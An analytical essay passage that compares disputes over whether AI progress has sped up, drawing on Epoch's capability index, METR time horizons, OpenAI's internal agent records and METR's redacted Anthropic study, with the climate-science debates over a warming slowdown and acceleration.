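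Subsidies also distort the figures, because companies can use investors' money to charge customers less than the service costs. At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents came to more than $600 a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 in October. The researchers weren't paying those prices, and the increase shows only that they used the agents much more.

Surveys can estimate a tool's value without using prices by asking people what they would give up for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to the September post, reports such a survey of the company's research staff. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, for three months' access to frontier coding agents. These answers suggest that the agents are very valuable to OpenAI's researchers, but the choices were hypothetical, and few other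 workplaces have staff so practised at using AI.

Slow adoption further weakens the link between economic measures and capability. A firm may take years to reorganise its work around a new model, so revenue could keep rising long after models stopped improving. Conversely, a company that withholds its best model for safety reasons earns nothing from it. Economic measures are therefore better for judging how much AI matters to the economy than for identifying when AI progress speeds up or slows down.

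The objection that nobody audits the revenue figures is weakening. The public has often learned private AI companies' revenue from executives' remarks and leaks, but Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, and listed companies must publish audited accounts. Those accounts may not separate revenue by model.

### Records of real work inside AI companies

AI companies can also track how often their agents succeed at the tasks employees give them. Employees can assign longer tasks as the agents improve, so this measure isn't limited by a fixed list of questions.

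For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks and to estimate how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or users. Many successes involved human help, and in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours a researcher had intervened at least once. The November update gives success rates for agents working on their own:

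| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares such records with the benchmark trends. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon, as predicted from the Epoch index, would be about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his estimate, and about six hours for Google, 41 times his estimate. The original "AI 2027" scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates the task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

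Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's times are for newcomers to a project, and an insider may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to insiders, nine hours on METR's scale could be less than an hour on OpenAI's. That would leave gaps of about a factor of three and a factor of four, which would close in six or seven months on METR's current trend. The rest may come from the messiness of real work or from errors in the predictions. A five-point error on the Epoch index is enough to double or halve the predicted horizon.

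Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict. The size of that effect depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's type of curve to the success rates in the table, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours standing for the two ranges, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
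|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The same four success rates imply a doubling time of about five months at 50% success and 19 months at 80%. These figures are rough because two points barely determine a curve and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. But they show how agents could improve quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. The 80% figure matters to anyone who needs dependable help, but it is weaker evidence that progress in general has been slow.

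The mix of tasks is a larger problem for a long record. In OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. As with METR's suite, a change in the mix alone can move the result. If researchers went from equal numbers of each to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the overall rate would rise from 52% to 65.5%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain. Such changes could also make the gain look smaller, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving the March tasks to the October agents.

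Success at individual tasks also differs from success at research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with humans still involved, but that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

For now, outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' numbers, because the underlying records contain confidential work. Independent researchers can get access, as METR did when it examined Anthropic using internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. But the public still can't check everything METR found. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report.

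## Has the trend sped up? The question put to both records

The last of the four premises is that nobody can check a forecast or a claim about pace without a measure that keeps the same meaning over time. Climate scientists have such a measure and have used it in two disputes, one over whether warming slowed between 1998 and 2012 and a continuing one over whether it has recently sped up.

### The slowdown of 1998–2012

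In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC estimated that the planet had warmed by 0.05 °C per decade between 1998 and 2012, with a range from −0.05 to 0.15 °C. Its figure for 1951–2012 was 0.12 °C per decade. People called the slower period a "pause" or "hiatus", and opponents of climate policy cited it as evidence that global warming had stopped.

Much of the slowdown came from the choice of starting year. An exceptionally strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures for about a year, made 1998 very hot. A trend line through 15 yearly values is sensitive to the values at its ends. Raising the first value by $\delta$ changes the slope, in degrees per year, by

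$$\Delta b = -\frac{7}{280}\,\delta.$$

If El Niño made 1998 warmer by 0.2 °C, it lowered the trend for 1998 to 2012 by 0.005 °C a year, or 0.05 °C per decade. This is 7 × 0.2 / 280, where 7 is the number of years from 1998 to the middle year and 280 is the sum of the squared distances of all 15 years from the middle. The IPCC noted this problem. It gave a rate of 0.14 °C per decade for the 15 years starting in 1996, nearly three times the rate for the 15 years starting in 1998.

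Missing data also made warming look slower. When Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way filled the gaps in the HadCRUT4 temperature record, mainly in the fast-warming Arctic, its trend for 1997–2012 rose from 0.05 to 0.12 °C per decade.

A third cause was the change from ships to buoys. Ships' readings of sea temperature are on average about 0.12 °C warmer than buoys'. Suppose buoys' share of the readings rises from 20% to 70% over 15 years. Even if the sea stays at the same temperature, the average reading falls by 0.06 °C, which looks like cooling of 0.04 °C per decade.

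In 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at NOAA corrected for this by adding 0.12 °C to the buoy readings. Critics asked why they had adjusted the better instruments to match the worse ones, but subtracting 0.12 °C from the ships' readings would have given the same trend. Another correction in the same revision had about twice the effect. NOAA had assumed that the error in ships' readings stayed constant after 1941, but a comparison with night-time air temperatures at sea showed that it had changed.

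The revision raised NOAA's estimated warming rate for 1998–2012 from 0.039 to 0.086 °C per decade. For 2000–2014, the revised rate was 0.116 °C per decade, almost the same as the 0.113 °C for 1950–1999. Lamar Smith, who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, accused the scientists of altering the data to get the result they wanted and subpoenaed their emails.

Zeke Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues tested the revision in 2017 without relying on NOAA's corrections. They built separate ocean records from buoys, satellites and Argo floats, which are drifting robots that measure the ocean's temperature as they rise. Each record used only one type of instrument, so none could contain a false step from combining ship and buoy readings. All three agreed better with NOAA's new series, which showed the oceans warming by 0.12 °C per decade since 2000, than with its old one,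 which showed 0.07 °C.

Some disagreement remained even with the better data. John Fyfe and colleagues argued in 2016 that the planet had still warmed more slowly in the early 2000s than in the late twentieth century, largely because of natural changes in the Pacific. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues replied in 2017 that the long-term trend had not changed significantly since the 1970s. Every noisy record has a flattest stretch, so a statistical test of that stretch has to account for how it was chosen. Both claims can be true, because warming can slow for a while by chance without a change in the underlying trend.

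The record heat of 2014–2016 then made it hard to argue that warming had stopped. The IPCC settled the matter in 2021, eight years after its 2013 assessment. It called the slower warming of 1998–2012 a temporary event, in which natural variation had partly offset human-caused warming. The ocean had kept gaining heat throughout.

### Whether warming has recently sped up

In 2023 and 2024 the global temperature broke records by wide margins, and the question became whether warming had sped up this time, rather than slowed down. Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues tested for a faster trend in *A Recent Surge in Global Warming Is Not Detectable Yet* (2024). They fitted straight lines that could change slope at any date, and accounted for having searched for that date and for the tendency of warm years to follow one another. In most temperature series, they found no change in slope after the 1970s.

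They also calculated that the warming rate would have to increase by at least 55% for their test to detect the change. If the earlier rate was 0.20 °C per decade, the test would probably have missed an increase to 0.28 °C, and would have detected only a new rate of about 0.31 °C or more. Their result therefore doesn't show that the rate stayed the same.

Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reached the opposite conclusion in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026) by reducing the noise first. They estimated how much of each temperature reading came from El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun, roughly as

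$$T(t) = \text{trend}(t) + a\,E(t) + b\,V(t) + c\,S(t) + \text{noise},$$

where $E$, $V$ and $S$ measure those three influences, with suitable delays. After subtracting them, they found a significant acceleration in all five temperature series that they tested. The planet had warmed by just under 0.2 °C per decade from 1970 to 2015 and by about 0.35 °C per decade since.

The new rate depends on only about ten years of data and on how well the equation removes the effect of El Niño, which varies from one event to the next. The 2025 edition of the yearly update to the IPCC's figures used a different method to isolate human-caused warming and put the rate for 2015–2024 at 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C. That is about a third faster than the earlier rate, rather than three quarters faster.

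Evidence from other instruments favours a real acceleration. The planet's rate of heat gain, which Forster and colleagues estimate mostly from ocean measurements, more than doubled between 1976–1995 and 2006–2025. Cuts in sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight, are a plausible cause. Researchers can take for granted that a degree was the same size in 1990 as in 2024. Their remaining dispute is mainly over how large the change is and how much confidence ten years of data can justify.

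### The break in AI trends in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar change in METR's data, where horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months) and have since grown tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months).

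Epoch AI tested the change more carefully in April 2026. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola,

$$y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t},$$

which rises to infinity at the date $t_0$.

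A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so the researchers fitted each curve only to data up to a certain date and checked how well it predicted the next six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the test. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which was to draw a straight line between record-setting models. Without that step, a company that split one large improvement into many small releases could make progress look faster.

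On the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions overall, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This fit implies that progress sped up once and then became steady again. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. Forecasts several years ahead differ greatly depending on which curve is used.

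WeirdML showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate draw mainly on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning, so progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

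### Steeper tests as a rival explanation

Lewis suspects that part of the break comes from the tests, because newer benchmarks have steeper slopes and so separate the models more sharply.

Suppose capability grows by exactly 1 unit a year. On a test with a slope of 1, the logarithm of a model's odds of success also rises by 1 a year. On a test with a slope of 1.5, it rises by 1.5. A researcher who assumed that every test had a slope of 1 would read the odds directly as capability:

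| | Older tests | Newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| True growth per year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slope | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Rise in log odds per year | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Growth if all slopes are taken as 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Growth if the slopes are known | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ECI avoids the simple form of this mistake because it estimates a slope for each benchmark, but its fitting method includes a penalty that pulls the slopes towards a common value so that sparse data don't produce extreme ones. Lewis's estimate that the newer benchmarks are 1.5 times as steep as the older ones includes the effect of this penalty. Without the penalty, they are about twice as steep. If the larger figure is right and the index corrects only for the smaller one, steady growth looks 2/1.5, or 1.33, times as fast as it is.

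An artefact of that size would explain only part of the change. The ECI's pace rose by a factor of about 1.9, and dividing that by 1.33 leaves about 1.4. The unpenalised slopes are also noisier, so the true error could be smaller.

A change in what the tests cover can make progress appear to speed up even when no skill is improving faster. Suppose models improve at constant rates of 1 unit a year in general knowledge and 2 units a year in reasoning. If the older tests depend 80% on knowledge and 20% on reasoning, scores on them rise by 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units a year. If the newer tests reverse those shares, scores rise by 1.8 units a year, 1.5 times as fast.

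The index can correct for this too if enough models get informative scores on both old and new tests, because the new tests will then look steeper in direct comparison. But few models have informative scores on both.

METR's chart shows a speed-up at about the same time. Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation, though people often cite it as such. METR's suite combines very short tasks, which mostly need a single step, with longer ones that need many steps in a row. If a model's chance of getting a step right rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of getting five steps right rises from $0.8^5$, or 33%, to $0.9^5$, or 59%. In log odds, the five-step gain is about a third larger than the one-step gain. The long tasks therefore separate the models more sharply, just as the newer benchmarks do, and the trend in METR's data bends at about the point where models master the short tasks.

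He found a symptom of the mismatch in the results for Claude Opus 4.6. When he changed all its failures on short tasks to successes, its 50% horizon fell by about a quarter, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Since better performance can lower the score, the horizon is not a simple measure of capability, at least at the upper end of its range.

Fithian found a flat stretch between human times of about 2 and 30 minutes, which models could have crossed quickly in 2023 and 2024 without improving much. If this were the only reason for the faster trend, horizons should have grown more slowly once models passed the stretch around the end of 2024. Growth didn't slow, and METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months is evidence of a real speed-up on this kind of task.

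WeirdML fits Lewis's explanation, because it is a single test whose slope doesn't change partway through the record, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well. Measurement error probably accounts for some of the 2024 break, but only an unusually large error would account for all of it.

### An S-curve in the same data

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the opposite claim, that growth is already levelling off. It disputes METR's conclusion that an S-curve fitted to its horizons would not start to level off until far in the future. The researchers fitted such a curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed.

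An S-curve makes predictions that later data can check. If the horizon $h$ follows a standard logistic curve with a ceiling $K$, then its proportional growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = r\left(1-\frac{h}{K}\right),$$

where $r$ is the rate at the beginning. At the inflection point $h$ is half of $K$, so the horizon can at most double from there, and its growth rate has already fallen by half. Suppose the inflection came at six hours, which was roughly METR's reading for the leading model at the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. No later model could then exceed 12 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more within a few months, and doubling times have become shorter instead of longer.

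This argument counts against a curve fitted to the horizon in minutes. But a curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon could have a much higher ceiling, and the present data would not rule that curve out. Whether growth has passed an inflection point can therefore depend on the scale, and so can whether it has accelerated.

The paper also proposes a second model, in which capability is the sum of two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. The first can level off while the second is still rising steeply, so a speed-up in 2024 would be expected under this model. The paper shows that the combined curve would reach an inflection point in the near future, but it presents this result to demonstrate how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as a forecast.

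*METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown, for a more specific reason. Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and they can do so only until it takes up a sizeable share of their computing power. The post predicted that the pace would fall in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR published a doubling time of 3.6 months, exactly the rate the post described, so that measure did not yet show a slowdown. A few more years of data would distinguish two S-curves from a lasting exponential, if test suites have enough hard tasks.

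### METR's study at Anthropic

The newest claim of acceleration concerns a single company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on 11 weeks with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with its staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, a version METR calls AECI.

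Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. Scores on the internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* gives the same result by saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

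A confidence interval shows how far the estimate might move by chance if the method is right, but the method involves several choices. The wider range across METR's alternative analyses is therefore more useful. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this range runs from a factor of 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's, the factor fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first is right, the higher estimate could be much too high. For example, if the earlier pace was really 13.5 points a year but the index showed 10, a recent pace of 19 points a year would look like a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.4.

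Another choice was whether to include unreleased Anthropic models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7, and METR's factor was higher because METR had data from newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026, and another from 2022.

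The unreleased models make it harder to argue that the trend had a single jump, at Mythos Preview, with the same rate before and after it. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see it that way. Unlike a single jump, a faster trend leads to a gap that grows over time.

A study of how fast a company is progressing internally should include unreleased models, but it should date all models the same way. Suppose models improve by 15 points a year and a company releases each one three months after training ends. If a graph dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, an old and a new model plotted 12 months apart actually finished training 15 months apart. The graph shows a gain of 18.75 points in a year instead of 15, an apparent speed-up of 25% with no change in the real pace.

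### How far outsiders can check it

Anthropic's internal index combines external benchmarks with internal ones, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview. The index's scores are therefore not comparable with those of Epoch AI's public ECI, and nobody outside Anthropic can recompute them.

The difference mattered for Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concluded from Anthropic's scores that the company had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that outside estimates put the same model on the public index's existing trend. Todd also thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

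Scores on the public index allow a rough check of METR's result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) scores 143, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores about 162. Scores rose by about 14 points a year between the first two models and 18 between the second and third, which is 1.3 times as fast. This calculation uses only three models and divides the record in May 2025 instead of October 2025, so it can't rule out a factor of 1.9. It does suggest that the public evidence for a recent speed-up at Anthropic is weaker than the internal evidence.

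According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had given them little thought.

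The redactions limit the study more than any of these problems. METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so seeing it might not settle the matter for outsiders. Scripps News mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

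In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and he promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He defends the redactions by arguing that details of what is driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. This is a real reason for secrecy, but it doesn't apply to climate science, because publishing a ship's log has no effect on global temperature.

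The answer also matters in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. When a company's obligations depend on an estimate of pace, it has an interest in the result, which is a strong argument for having someone else make the estimate.

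### What helped to settle each dispute

The four disputes differ in what the participants had to work with:

| Claim | Raw data | Another kind of instrument | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming slowed, 1998–2012 | Public | Satellites and Argo floats | Degree |
| Warming has sped up | Public | Measurements of ocean heat | Degree |
| AI progress sped up in 2024 | Mostly public | Time horizons, with similar weaknesses | Index point |
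| Anthropic has sped up since October 2025 | Confidential | Other internal evidence, mostly redacted | Index point |

Because the temperature data were public, critics of the slowdown could find that the Arctic was missing and that the starting year was warm, and Hausfather and colleagues could test NOAA's revision without its cooperation. The 2024 break in AI trends is almost as easy to check. Lewis could recalculate the benchmark slopes and edit Opus 4.6's results because Epoch AI and METR publish their data, but nobody can do the same with Anthropic's index.

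The second kind of instrument helped most to settle whether warming had slowed. Readings from Argo floats and ships' engine rooms don't share errors, so their agreement was strong evidence. The ECI and METR's time horizon have more in common, because both fit a logistic curve to results from tests, mostly of programming and reasoning, that researchers chose with current models in mind.

Scientists could correct the error in the temperature record because ships and buoys measure the same water in the same fixed unit. They compared nearby readings, found a difference of 0.12 °C and applied it to the whole record. When scores rise faster on a new AI benchmark than on an old one, researchers have no independent quantity to compare both against. They have to estimate the difference between the benchmarks from the same AI models whose progress they want to measure.

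Random noise is a much smaller obstacle to detecting a change in the rate for AI than for climate, although doubts about the scale are a much larger problem for AI. The global temperature varies naturally by about 0.1 °C from year to year, which equals five years of warming at 0.2 °C per decade, so ten years of data are barely enough to detect a change in the rate. The ECI rises by about 15 points a year, and the uncertainty of a well-tested model's score is two or three points, equal to about two months of progress.

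An imperfect scale can confirm a change that is larger than its plausible errors, and climate scientists argued for years over a small change even though temperature has a fixed unit. If the AI tests could produce a false speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5 times, then a claimed factor of 1.4 proves little, a factor of 1.9 is suggestive, and a factor of 3 would be hard to attribute to test error. People can also check a claim about a single measure, such as the claim that the length of programming tasks AI can complete is doubling faster than before. But the present evidence cannot settle whether progress in AI capability in general has sped up.

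Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by giving one fixed set of tests to every frontier model since 2023, much as the buoy-only record uses a single type of instrument. No newer test with a steeper trend could then enter the record partway through. WeirdML comes closest to such a record and shows no speed-up, but it covers only one kind of problem.
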